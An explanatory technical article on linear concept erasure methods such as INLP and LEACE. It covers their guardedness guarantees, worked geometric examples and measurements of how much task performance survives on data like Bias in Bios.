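# How much task performance survives linear concept erasure: guarantees and measurements

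## What linear concept erasure is and how its cost is measured

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods for editing the internal vectors of a neural network so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen attribute from them. The attribute may be the gender of the person a text describes, the part of speech of a word, or the language of a sentence. Fairness researchers aim to build classifiers whose decisions do not depend on a protected attribute. Interpretability researchers remove an attribute, run the rest of the network and observe how its behaviour changes. Both uses require the edit to leave everything else intact, but it often does not. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) give the example of a system that screens job applications, where erasing gender can also make the system worse at telling professions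 apart because some professions are strongly associated with gender.

Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation, or embedding, at that layer. In the smaller version of BERT, the Google language model that much of this research uses, the list holds 768 numbers for every word or word fragment. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with 768 dimensions. A linear classifier computes a score for each class by multiplying each number in the representation by a weight, then adding up the products and a constant. The last layer of most classification networks is a linear classifier, usually called the head. The concept, written Z, is the attribute to remove, and the main task, written Y, is the prediction that should survive the removal.

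Researchers test whether a representation contains a concept by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the vectors. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) stressed that high probe accuracy shows the information is available, but not that the network uses it. The paper instead erased the concept and measured the damage to the main task, a method that works only if the erasure does little other damage.

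### Projections

Most erasure methods edit a representation with a projection, a linear map that maps the space onto a smaller subspace and leaves points already in that subspace unchanged. This subspace is the projection's range. The directions that the projection sends to zero form its kernel.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which introduced least-squares concept erasure, an edit designed to guard a concept with the smallest possible change, gives an example with four points. The points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have the concept value +1, and the points (1, 0) and (−1, −2) have −1. The horizontal coordinate contains no information about the concept. The vertical coordinate is the sum of the horizontal coordinate and the concept value, so an eraser has to collapse the vertical direction. An orthogonal projection moves every point vertically onto the horizontal axis. An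 oblique projection can instead move the points vertically onto the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal, so that (1, 2) and (1, 0) meet at (1, 1), and the other two meet at (−1, −1). The two projections have the same kernel but different ranges. After either projection, each location holds one point of each concept value, so a point's position no longer contains information about the concept. The mean squared distance that the points move is 2 for the orthogonal projection and 1 for the oblique one, which uses the horizontal coordinate to reconstruct part of the vertical coordinate.

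### Linear guardedness

The definition of "no linear classifier can recover the concept" has become stricter over time. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear classifier for the concept and projects out its direction. The paper's criterion was that no linear classifier should be more accurate than always guessing the most common label. This test is fairly coarse. If 95% of examples share a label, a probe can raise its estimate for the rare label from 5% to 40% on the right examples and still guess the common label every time.

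Belrose and colleagues replaced accuracy with a whole class of losses. A representation X linearly guards Z if it is among the worst possible inputs for a linear predictor of Z, for every non-negative loss that is convex in the prediction. Cross-entropy and squared error both belong to this class. They proved that guardedness is equivalent to each of these conditions:

- For every convex loss, no linear predictor b + WX has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.
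- All classes have the same mean representation: E[X | Z = j] = E[X] for every class j.
- Every component of X has zero covariance with every component of Z, where Z is a vector with a 1 in the position of the class and 0 elsewhere.
- Every linear function of X has the same average output in every class, a property called statistical parity.

The surprising member of the list is the equality of means, since it concerns only the centres of the classes and ignores their shapes. It suffices because of Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, the average of the values is at least as large as the value at the average. Applied within each class, this gives

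E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + W·E[X | Z], Z)] = E[L(b + W·E[X], Z)].

The left side is the expected loss of an arbitrary linear predictor. The middle expression is the loss after replacing every example with its class mean, which the predictor's linearity allows. If all class means are equal, the predictor gives the same output for every class, and the right side is the loss of a constant. So no linear predictor can do better than the best constant. The converse needs only cross-entropy loss. If a constant minimises it, setting the derivatives to zero forces the class means to be equal. The covariance condition is equivalent to equal class means because Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) equals P(Z = j) times the difference between E[Xᵢ | Z = j] and E[Xᵢ].

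This gives a simple test for whether a projection P guards the concept. Let Σ be the matrix of covariances between representation and concept. After the edit the covariance is PΣ, which is zero exactly when the kernel of P contains every column of Σ. The test places no condition on the range of P. In the four-point example Σ is vertical, so any projection that maps the vertical direction to zero passes. Holstege and colleagues observe that LEACE and spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal method, have the same kernel and differ only in their range. Much of the dispute over how far erasure reduces task performance is about how much the choice of range matters.

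### What guardedness leaves open

Classes with equal means can still differ in other ways, which a nonlinear classifier can exploit. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, to remove the distinction between male-biased and female-biased words. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, also nonlinear, did no better than chance, so how much gender information can be recovered depends on the classifier used.

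Applying a threshold to a linear score makes the result nonlinear. Suppose a one-number representation equals −1 for nine in ten members of group A and 9 for the rest, and 1 for nine in ten members of group B and −9 for the rest. Both means are zero, so the number guards the group, and logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy, can do no better than a constant prediction. Yet the rule "positive means B" is right 90% of the time. Statistical parity here applies to average scores and does not extend to the decisions a system makes from them.

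Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, worked out what this means for a main-task classifier with several classes. Suppose there are four clusters, one in each quadrant of the plane, and diagonally opposite clusters share a concept value. No straight line separates the two values. But if the main task has four classes that match the quadrants, a softmax classifier (a linear classifier that converts scores into probabilities) will predict the quadrant, and its predictions will leak the concept because the quadrant determines it. They proved that such a leak cannot happen for a two-class task and a two-valued concept, but they assumed that the representation is guarded against a simplified family of models whose probabilities take only two values. That assumption excludes cases like the threshold example.

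Guardedness is also an average over a dataset, so it doesn't guarantee that a concept is erased within each subgroup. *Null It Out* warns that gender may be unpredictable across all professions and still predictable among nurses alone. This matters for fairness because the usual measures compare men and women within a profession. The paper's remedy was to train the gender classifier in each round of INLP on members of one randomly chosen profession. Finally, the equivalences hold for the distribution used to compute the means. On new data the class means will match only approximately, and Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell left precise bounds for finite samples to future research.

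### Four kinds of cost

Papers in this field report quite different quantities when they claim that an edit did little harm.

To measure *accuracy with a refitted head*, the researcher keeps the rest of the network fixed and replaces the old head with a new one trained on the erased vectors. This accuracy measures how much linearly usable information about the main task remains, in any direction. Ravfogel and colleagues included this step in their procedure for fair classification because the old head may work poorly on the projected vectors.

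To measure *accuracy or loss with a frozen head*, researchers give the erased vectors to the old head without retraining it. Its performance depends on what information survives and whether that information lies in directions the old weights respond to. In the four-point example, a head that uses only the vertical coordinate gives every point the same score after the orthogonal projection but still separates left from right after the oblique projection. A refitted head would separate left from right perfectly in both cases. Frozen heads are the norm in language modelling, where retraining the last layer typically takes too much compute, and they are necessary when the purpose is to explain the original model. Elazar and colleagues measured word-prediction accuracy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which captures how far the model's whole distribution over words shifts. Belrose and colleagues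 also measured language-model loss in bits per byte of text. When the erasure happens in an earlier layer, all the layers after it stay frozen as well.

Change in geometry is usually measured by the mean squared edit, E‖r(X) − X‖², where r(X) is the representation after erasure. Other measures include the distances between pairs of vectors, the nearest neighbours of a word, and the agreement between vector similarity and human judgements of similarity. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) adds the loss of matrix rank and the cosine similarity between a layer before and after the edit. None of these measures involves the main task. In the four-point example, one edit is twice as large as the other, but a refitted classifier performs equally well after both. A small edit can also greatly reduce the performance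 of a frozen head if it changes a direction that the head weights heavily.

Performance can be measured after further fine-tuning, which can let the network adapt to the edited vectors. As a limited check of this kind, Elazar and colleagues appended to each erased vector a 32-number code for the true value of the removed property, then fine-tuned the subsequent layers. If performance recovered, the missing property was enough to explain the damage. Recovery without such a code is harder to interpret, because the network may have learned to do without the concept or may have rebuilt it. Belrose and colleagues left open whether training under an erasure constraint would lead a network to encode the concept entirely nonlinearly.

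### The random-projection control

Almost any interference with a network's vectors lowers its performance somewhat, and removing many directions lowers it a lot. In experiments by Elazar and colleagues, INLP had to remove 738 directions from BERT's vectors to erase dependency labels, which describe the grammatical relation of each word to another. Removing 738 random directions instead lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%. The starting accuracy was high because the word to predict was visible in the input. Since removing random directions did this much damage, a large drop after erasing dependency labels would by itself have been little evidence that BERT uses grammar to predict words.

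The usual control is therefore a projection that removes the same number of random directions. Only damage beyond that caused by the control is evidence that the erased directions mattered in particular. The number has to match because the control's effect on performance depends heavily on it. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment with mean projection, which finds its directions from differences between class means. It needed to remove only 41 directions, and removing 41 random ones left accuracy at 93.98%. For erasure at every layer of a language model, Belrose and colleagues drew a new random subspace for each batch of text and averaged the losses to reduce noise.

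The random-direction control accounts for the number of dimensions lost, but not for other properties correlated with the concept that the erased directions may also carry. If erasing the concept-predicting directions hurts performance more than the control does, those directions were important to the main task. Showing that the loss of the concept itself caused the damage requires a further check, such as restoring the true labels.

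### Bias in Bios and the TPR gap

Work on fairness repeatedly uses the *Bias in Bios* dataset (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). The researchers searched sixteen crawls of the public web from 2014 to 2018 for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. Keeping the 28 most frequent occupations gave them 397,340 short English biographies, with a median length of 72 tokens. The classes are very uneven, with 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers. They inferred gender from the pronouns in the text, which makes it binary, a simplification they acknowledge. The task is to predict the occupation from everything after the first sentence. In their invented example, a classifier must infer that Nancy Lee is a nurse from her degree and her years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support.

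The copy that Ravfogel and colleagues used for INLP has only 393,423 biographies because some pages had disappeared from the web. They used 255,710 for training, 39,369 for development and 98,344 for testing.

Papers that use this dataset report the TPR gap as well as accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) for a gender and an occupation is the share of people of that gender in that occupation whom the classifier assigns to it. The gap is the difference between the two genders' rates. If a classifier recognised 80% of male surgeons and 70% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons would be 0.10. To get one number for all 28 occupations, Ravfogel and colleagues take the root mean square of the gaps, which keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling.

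De-Arteaga and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by deleting first names and gendered words such as "she" and "Mr" from the text. Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps shrank, but significant gaps remained. Across three kinds of text representation, the correlation between the gap and the share of women in an occupation fell only from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74. The remaining words carry enough information about gender to sustain the bias, and in this dataset many of the words that indicate gender are also evidence of the occupation.

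## Iterative nullspace projection and what it guarantees

Earlier projection methods used directions that researchers chose by hand, such as the difference between the word vectors for "he" and "she". INLP learns its directions from labelled examples. When Ravfogel and colleagues compared the two approaches on word vectors, a linear classifier could still classify words by gender bias with 80.7% accuracy after they removed ten hand-picked directions, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP.

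### The algorithm

One round of INLP has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from the current vectors. Its weights form a matrix W with one row per class, or a single row w if the concept has two values.
2. Compute the orthogonal projection P onto the nullspace of W, which is the set of vectors x with Wx = 0. For a two-valued concept, P = I − ŵŵᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and ŵ is w scaled to length one. This projection subtracts from each vector its component along ŵ.
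3. Apply P to all the vectors and start again with the result.

After a round, the old classifier gives every example the same score, because W(Px) = 0. A newly trained classifier may still find the concept in another direction, so the procedure continues. In principle it stops when no linear classifier can beat the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, but the published pseudocode takes the number of rounds as an input. Ravfogel and colleagues used between 100 and 300 rounds for biographies. They admitted that their choice for a set of tweets was somewhat arbitrary, and suggested using the number of rounds to trade accuracy against the TPR gap. A fixed number of rounds does not by itself guarantee guardedness, so the user has to check by training one more classifier at the end.

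Multiplying hundreds of projection matrices accumulates rounding errors. The implementation therefore stores, for each classifier, the projection Rᵢ onto the span of its weight vectors, and computes the shared nullspace in one go:

N(W₁) ∩ … ∩ N(Wₙ) = N(R₁ + … + Rₙ).

The formula holds because xᵀ(R₁ + … + Rₙ)x equals ‖R₁x‖² + … + ‖Rₙx‖². This sum is zero only if every term is zero, which means x lies in every nullspace.

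If the variant that trains each gender classifier within a single profession fully succeeded, men and women would have the same mean vector m_y within each profession y. Gender could still be linearly predictable over the whole dataset, because the difference between the overall means of the two genders would be

Σ_y [P(Y = y | Z = 1) − P(Y = y | Z = 0)] m_y.

This sum is generally not zero if men and women are distributed differently across professions. The variant's goal therefore differs from linear guardedness in that it allows a vector to reveal as much about gender as profession does.

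### What the proofs establish

Ravfogel and colleagues proved three properties for binary concepts. One is that the weight vectors from different rounds are orthogonal, provided that training minimises a convex loss by stochastic gradient descent and starts from zero weights. For a linear model, each training step adds a multiple of an input vector to the weights. From the second round on, every input lies in the nullspace of w₁, the first round's weight vector, so the weights stay in that nullspace too.

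Orthogonality implies that the product of the projections is itself a projection. With R₁ = ŵ₁ŵ₁ᵀ and R₂ = ŵ₂ŵ₂ᵀ, the product R₁R₂ is zero, and so

P₂P₁ = (I − R₂)(I − R₁) = I − R₁ − R₂ = P₁P₂.

The order of the rounds therefore doesn't affect the combined matrix, and applying that matrix twice has the same effect as applying it once. Its range is the intersection of the nullspaces. If the training conditions fail, the weight vectors may not be orthogonal, but the nullspace formula still produces a valid projection.

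The third result, Lemma A.2 in the paper, limits how much one round can change the distance between two points. Let d be the distance before the projection, d_P the distance after it, and δ the difference between the points' coordinates along ŵ. By Pythagoras' theorem, d_P² = d² − δ², from which it follows that

d − |δ| ≤ d_P ≤ d.

Two points that are 5 apart and differ by 3 along ŵ are 4 apart after the projection, a change of 1, which is within the lemma's bound of 3. Two points with the same coordinate along ŵ stay the same distance apart. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the projection affects only the parts of the vectors that encode the protected attribute.

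This guarantee is weak for a procedure with hundreds of rounds. If the difference between two of BERT's 768-dimensional vectors is spread evenly over all directions, one round removes 1/768 of the squared distance and shortens the distance by less than 0.1%. Under this assumption, the vectors are 27% closer after 360 rounds and 80% closer after 738. The lemma allows a change of 3.6% of the original distance in each round, so after 28 rounds the total allowed change exceeds the whole distance and the bound provides no information.

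The lemma does not involve the main-task label Y. Two points from different task classes may differ only by a small amount along ŵ. The projection then maps them to the same point, so no classifier can separate them, although the distance between them changed very little. Concluding that the projection affects only the protected attribute would require ŵ to encode that attribute and nothing else.

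### Why INLP needs many rounds

Making a classifier w useless requires wᵀP = 0, so every output of P must lie in the nullspace of w. Guarding a concept requires a different condition, PΣ = 0. For a two-valued concept, the covariance Σ points along the difference between the class means, Δ = E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0]. An orthogonal projection that removes only ŵ therefore guards the concept only if ŵ is parallel to Δ.

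The classifier's weights are generally not parallel to Δ. A classifier fitted by least squares has weights proportional to Σ_XX⁻¹Δ, where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the representation. The inverse gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little, and uses correlations between features to cancel noise. This helps prediction, but it rotates the weights away from Δ unless Δ is an eigenvector of Σ_XX. Δ is always an eigenvector when the data have equal variance in all directions.

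Suppose four biographies are each represented by two coordinates, the first for profession and the second for gender. The two women are a surgeon at (1, 1) and a nurse at (−1, 3). The two men are a surgeon at (1, −3) and a nurse at (−1, −1). The profession and gender labels are uncorrelated because each gender has one surgeon and one nurse. The mean is (0, 2) for the women and (0, −2) for the men, so removing the gender coordinate makes the means equal and leaves the profession coordinate unchanged.

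INLP removes a different direction. A support vector machine maximizes the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. A gender classifier that uses only the gender coordinate has a margin of 1. Weights proportional to (1, 1) raise the margin to √2, about 1.41, and least squares gives the same direction. Projecting out this direction moves the female surgeon and the male nurse to the origin, the female nurse to (−2, 2) and the male surgeon to (2, −2). The distance between the class means falls only from 4 to 2.83. A new classifier can still get three of the four genders right, so INLP runs a second round, which moves all four points to the origin. This guards gender but also removes all information about profession.

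INLP reaches linear guardedness if it continues until no linear classifier achieves a lower cross-entropy loss than a constant, since the class means must then be equal. However, it may have to delete far more than Δ to get there. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed mean projection, which removes Δ directly, and reported that a single projection eliminates linear separability and affects the overall space less than INLP does. The covariance condition proved in *LEACE* explains why one projection is enough for a two-valued concept. Ravfogel and colleagues had come close to this idea when they compared INLP with partial least squares, an older regression method that finds directions by maximising covariance with Z. They considered that method less suited to classification, but *LEACE* later showed that this covariance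 is exactly what an eraser has to remove.

For a two-valued concept, each round removes one dimension, so 300 rounds on BERT vectors can remove 300 of the 768. For a concept with k classes, W has k rows and a round can remove up to k dimensions. In *LEACE*'s replication of amnesic probing, 20 rounds with 18 part-of-speech tags removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than the majority rate. Guardedness required removing only 17. The covariance matrix has one column per tag, and its columns sum to zero because every word has exactly one tag, so they span at most 17 dimensions.

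### Probes that learn the main task

The tilted gender classifier in the biography example is an instance of a more general problem. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on main-task features even when it has no accuracy to gain from them. They called a feature concept-causal if it changes when the concept in the input changes, and treated all other features as main-task features. Their theorem concerns two-valued labels, a representation centred at zero and a probe trained to maximise its margin. It makes three further assumptions:

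- The representation is fixed and splits cleanly into concept features z_p and task features z_m.
- The concept features alone separate the two concept values perfectly with a linear boundary.
- Among the examples nearest to the boundary of the ideal probe, which uses only z_p, the task features also separate the two concept values.

The first two assumptions favour the probe because the ideal solution exists and is easy to express. The third is a mild form of spurious correlation because it concerns only the nearest examples, which in the biography case are the female surgeon and the male nurse.

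The proof rotates the ideal probe by a small angle θ towards the task features while keeping the length of its weight vector fixed. The contribution of the concept features shrinks by a factor of cos θ, a loss of roughly θ²/2, while that of the task features grows with sin θ, or roughly θ. For a small enough angle, the gain exceeds the loss for every example nearest the boundary, and the other examples are far enough away that any loss there does not reduce the margin. Some rotation therefore always increases the margin. The result is also relevant to logistic regression because, under mild conditions, it converges to the maximum-margin solution on separable data if training continues indefinitely.

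Once the probe gives weight to both kinds of feature, projecting out its direction mixes them. The task features after the first round are

z_m − (ŵ_m·z_m + ŵ_p·z_p) ŵ_m,

where ŵ_m and ŵ_p are the two parts of ŵ. They now depend on the concept features z_p. In the biography example, the new profession coordinate is half the difference between the old profession and gender coordinates. A surgeon at (1, 3) moves to (−1, 1), and a frozen head that looks only at the profession coordinate will classify her as a nurse. The head made no use of gender before the edit, but its output depends on gender afterwards. Later rounds cannot undo the mixing because a projection has no inverse.

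The theorem also covers a probe that uses only task features. The first round then damages the task features and leaves the concept intact, a case Kumar and colleagues considered very unlikely. The last part of the theorem is that the vectors keep shrinking as long as each new direction lies outside the span of the earlier ones, so enough rounds can reduce them to zero. This is true of any long series of such projections, and its practical effect depends on when the user stops.

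### Experiments with a clean classifier

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that did not use the concept. They trained each main-task classifier only on examples with a single value of the concept, so the concept could not help it predict the task label, and then ran INLP on its representation with the head frozen. An ideal eraser would leave such a classifier's predictions unchanged. They varied the correlation between task and concept through κ, the share of examples on which the two binary labels agree, where 0.5 means no correlation. For the three real datasets they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and for the synthetic one they summed GloVe word vectors.

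| Dataset | Main task | Concept | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-Text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | 50%, or chance, at every κ tested |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Presence of negation words | Chance, except at κ = 0.5 |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60%, except at κ = 0.5 |
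| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race | Below 60%, except at κ = 0.5 |

On the synthetic data, accuracy fell faster when the correlation was higher. At κ = 0.8, main-task accuracy began to drop in the seventh round of INLP. By then, changing the length of a sentence moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP. Stopping at the first drop in accuracy would therefore have left a classifier that depended more on the concept than the original did.

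These results also undermine amnesic probing with INLP, since accuracy fell even though the classifier had not used the concept. The random-projection control would probably not reveal the error, because random directions don't tend to align with the task features.

The experiments are less conclusive about how much information INLP destroys. The head was frozen, so usable task information may have survived in directions the head does not use. Frozen-head results are therefore not enough to support Kumar and colleagues' claim that INLP eventually removes all task-relevant features, although their theorem shows that each round permanently removes some information.

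The rise in damage with κ also has two possible causes. The probe may tilt towards task features for geometric reasons, as it does in the biography example, where a better direction would have avoided the loss. Or the task features may predict the concept, in which case guardedness requires changing them. Kumar and colleagues noted the second effect when they tested adversarial training, which trains a network against a probe for the concept. On MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy levelled off at a value that rose with κ instead of falling to 50%. They explained that the task features would still predict the concept with accuracy κ even if every concept feature were removed.

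*LEACE* cites Kumar and colleagues' finding that INLP causes needless "collateral damage", and adds that applying INLP at several layers of a language model reduces its output to gibberish. Its alternative uses covariances, rather than a trained probe, to compute which directions to remove, which avoids the geometric tilt. Kumar and colleagues also propose a sanity check, that erasure should leave a clean classifier unchanged. However, no guarding method can pass this check when the classifier's average score differs between the concept groups, because guardedness makes those averages equal and the scores therefore have to change.

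## Least-squares concept erasure and the smallest possible edit

An affine edit r(x) = Px + b linearly guards a concept Z if and only if PΣ = 0, where Σ = Cov(X, Z). The constant b makes no difference, and P does not have to be a projection. The zero matrix satisfies this condition, although it maps every input to the same point. Belrose and colleagues therefore derived LEACE, the edit that guards the concept while changing the representation as little as possible.

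### The formula

Least-squares concept erasure measures the change from a representation X to its edited version r(X) by E‖r(X) − X‖²_M, where ‖v‖²_M = vᵀMv and M is any positive semidefinite matrix. If M is the identity, this is the mean squared edit in ordinary distance. If M is the inverse covariance matrix of the representation, it is the mean squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to shifts in directions where the data vary little. The method allows other choices of M because, for small edits, any smooth measure of divergence between the old and new vectors is approximately a quadratic form in the edit.

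One might expect each M to have its own best eraser, but a single map is optimal for all of them:

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − E[X]).

Here W is the whitening matrix (Σ_XX^½)⁺, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ. The superscript + denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. Whitening is a change of coordinates after which the data have equal variance in all directions and no correlations. From right to left, the formula describes three steps:

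1. Subtract the mean from x and whiten the result.
2. Keep only the component in the directions that covary with the concept.
3. Undo the whitening and subtract the result from x.

This is the same as whitening the data, projecting out the concept directions orthogonally, and unwhitening.

In the four-point example, where X₁ is the horizontal coordinate and X₂ = X₁ + Z is the vertical one, the points form a parallelogram. Whitening turns it into a square, with the two Z = +1 points at the ends of one side and the two Z = −1 points at the ends of the opposite side. The projection moves the points along the other two sides to the midpoints of those sides. Unwhitening then maps the midpoints to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the same locations that the oblique projection gave earlier.

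### Why one edit is smallest in every norm

The proof starts with the constant b. For any P, an edit that shifts the mean of the data by a vector c adds cᵀMc to the cost, so the best b leaves the mean unchanged. The remaining problem is to choose P for data centred at zero.

Now choose perpendicular axes along which M is diagonal, with entries m₁, …, m_d. The cost becomes

Σᵢ mᵢ E[(PᵢᵀX − Xᵢ)²],

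where Pᵢ is the i-th row of P. Each row appears in only one term, and the guarding condition also applies to each row separately, as PᵢᵀΣ = 0. The problem therefore splits into d separate least-squares problems. For each coordinate Xᵢ, the task is to find the linear function of X that comes closest to Xᵢ while having zero covariance with Z. The weight mᵢ multiplies the whole of its problem and so has no effect on the solution.

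Each of these problems can be solved geometrically by treating the linear functions of X as vectors, with covariance as their inner product. A vector's length is then its standard deviation, and two vectors are perpendicular when they are uncorrelated. The functions uncorrelated with Z form a subspace, and the closest function to Xᵢ in that subspace is the perpendicular projection of Xᵢ onto it. Whitening changes the coordinates so that the covariance inner product becomes the usual dot product, which is why the formula can use an ordinary orthogonal projection between W and W⁺. The axes depend on M, but because the projection is linear, the solutions combine into the same map for any choice of axes.

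In the four-point example, X₁ has no covariance with Z, so the edit leaves it unchanged. The functions of X that are uncorrelated with Z are the multiples of X₁, and the expected squared difference between aX₁ and X₂ is (a − 1)² + 1. This is smallest when a = 1, so the edit replaces X₂ with X₁.

Because the result holds for every M, LEACE does not depend on the coordinates used to store the vectors. After an invertible linear change of coordinates, ordinary distance corresponds to a different M in the old coordinates, but the same edit is optimal for both. If some directions have zero variance, the optimal edit is unique except in those directions, which the formula leaves unchanged. The theorem covers only affine edits and average squared change, so it does not limit how far a single vector may move.

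### The size of the edit for a two-valued concept

When Z has two values, one number can represent it, and Σ becomes a single vector s = Cov(X, Z), which points along the difference between the class means. Let S be the covariance matrix of X, assumed invertible, and μ the mean. The LEACE formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − t·s, with t = sᵀS⁻¹(x − μ) / (sᵀS⁻¹s).

The variance of t is 1/(sᵀS⁻¹s), so the mean squared edit is

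|s|² / (sᵀS⁻¹s).

Mean projection, the orthogonal projection that removes the difference between the class means, also shifts each point along s, but by t = sᵀ(x − μ)/|s|². The variance of this t is sᵀSs/|s|⁴, so the mean squared edit is

sᵀSs / |s|².

The version with a constant term leaves the mean of the data unchanged. Without that term, the projection also moves the mean, which adds (sᵀμ)²/|s|² to the mean squared size of the edit.

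The methods differ in the score that sets how far each point moves. LEACE uses the weights S⁻¹s, the weights of the least-squares classifier for Z. Mean projection uses s itself. A round of INLP with a least-squares classifier uses S⁻¹s for both the score and the direction of movement. It has the same range as LEACE, the subspace of vectors x for which sᵀS⁻¹x = 0. INLP moves points onto this subspace at right angles, whereas LEACE moves them parallel to the difference between the class means.

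By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |s|⁴ is at most (sᵀSs)(sᵀS⁻¹s), so the mean-projection edit is never smaller than the LEACE edit. The two edits are equal exactly when s is an eigenvector of S. White data always satisfy this condition, and *MidSteer* (2026) uses this fact to connect LEACE with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its internal vectors. The paper proves that removing a concept by projecting away its direction is the same as LEACE when the data have zero mean and identity covariance.

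Real representations are far from white. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S, the mean-projection edit can be up to (κ + 1)²/(4κ) times as large as the LEACE edit. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, measured a κ of about 91,000 for the features of V-JEPA 2, a video model, on a set of hand images, which gives a bound of about 23,000. The edits differ by that much only if s lies half in the most variable direction and half in the least variable one, so the actual ratio of edit sizes for a given concept may be close to 1.

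### The four-point example with INLP

For the four points, S has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and s is (0, 1). The inverse of S has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), so sᵀS⁻¹s = 1 and sᵀSs = 2. The formulas therefore give the same edits as before, 1 for LEACE and 2 for mean projection.

INLP and LEACE both start from the classifier direction S⁻¹s = (−1, 1), which predicts the concept perfectly because X₂ − X₁ = Z. INLP removes this direction by projecting every point orthogonally onto the diagonal. The points with Z = +1 move to (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the points with Z = −1 move to (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). The mean squared edit is only 0.5, half that of LEACE, but the concept is not guarded because the class means still differ. A threshold between 0.5 and 1.5 on either coordinate classifies three of the four points correctly.

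A logistic regression trained on these points would, by symmetry, put its threshold at zero and classify only two of the four correctly. If INLP uses the trained classifier's accuracy as its stopping rule, it could therefore stop here with the concept still linearly available. If it continues, the second round removes the diagonal, the only remaining dimension, and sends all four points to the origin. The total edit is then 3, the entire variance of the data. A task that depends on X₁ falls to chance, although X₁ was uncorrelated with the concept and both LEACE and mean projection preserve it exactly.

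| Edit | Kernel | Range | Mean squared edit | Concept guarded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | Direction (−1, 1) | Diagonal | 0.5 | No |
| LEACE | Vertical direction | Diagonal | 1 | Yes |
| Mean projection | Vertical direction | Horizontal axis | 2 | Yes |
| INLP, two rounds | Whole plane | Origin | 3 | Yes |

Jin and colleagues proved a version of this example for normally distributed data. The two coordinates are S + aN and N, where S and N are independent and the concept is the sign of S. Removing one direction is always enough to guard the concept. An iterative eraser with a least-squares probe stops after one round if a = 0, but needs two for every other value of a, however small, and the second round again removes the last dimension. The four points have the same structure, with a = 1 and random signs in place of the normal variables.

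The same authors showed that mixing coordinates affects iterative erasure on real data. They trained probes to detect from V-JEPA 2 features whether a hand in an image was touching an object. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where chance is 0.5. Before erasure, the probes scored 0.822 with or without an invertible change of coordinates. After ten rounds of orthogonal erasure, newly trained probes scored 0.665 in the original coordinates and an average of 0.776 in five sets of mixed coordinates. When they used the data's covariance matrix to define right angles, the results were the same in all the coordinate systems they tried. With that definition and a least-squares classifier, one round of INLP is identical to LEACE.

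### Related erasers

A projection's kernel determines whether it guards the concept, and its range determines how far it moves the points. Most alternatives to LEACE use an orthogonal projection, which fixes the range as the orthogonal complement of the kernel.

Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends mean projection to concepts with more than two values. It projects out the first n left singular vectors of Σ, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how strongly the representation covaries with the concept along them. When n equals the rank of Σ, Belrose and colleagues call the method full-rank SAL. The kernel of this projection is exactly the column space of Σ, so it guards the concept. A smaller n leaves some covariance behind. For a two-valued concept, Σ has rank one and full-rank SAL is the same as mean projection.

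Fair PCA is a variant of principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which they vary most. It keeps the directions of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the columns of Σ. Its kernel contains the column space of Σ and any low-variance directions the user chooses to drop, so it also guards the concept. If the user drops no extra directions, it removes the same subspace as full-rank SAL.

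Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE) learns the kernel of an orthogonal projection of fixed rank. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept while training the projection to prevent that prediction. Guardedness depends on how well the training succeeds. For a two-valued concept, a fully successful RLACE solution that removes a single direction must remove s, so it is the same as mean projection but takes longer to compute.

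*LEACE* compares three of these methods at removing gender from the last-layer BERT vectors of biographies. It plots a gender classifier's accuracy against the mean squared edit, with INLP and RLACE each removing between 1 and 100 dimensions. Only LEACE, which removed one dimension, brought the classifier to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster than RLACE, since it needs only means and covariances. The comparison leaves out mean projection, which would also have reached chance by removing one dimension, so it does not show how much of LEACE's success depends on the oblique range.

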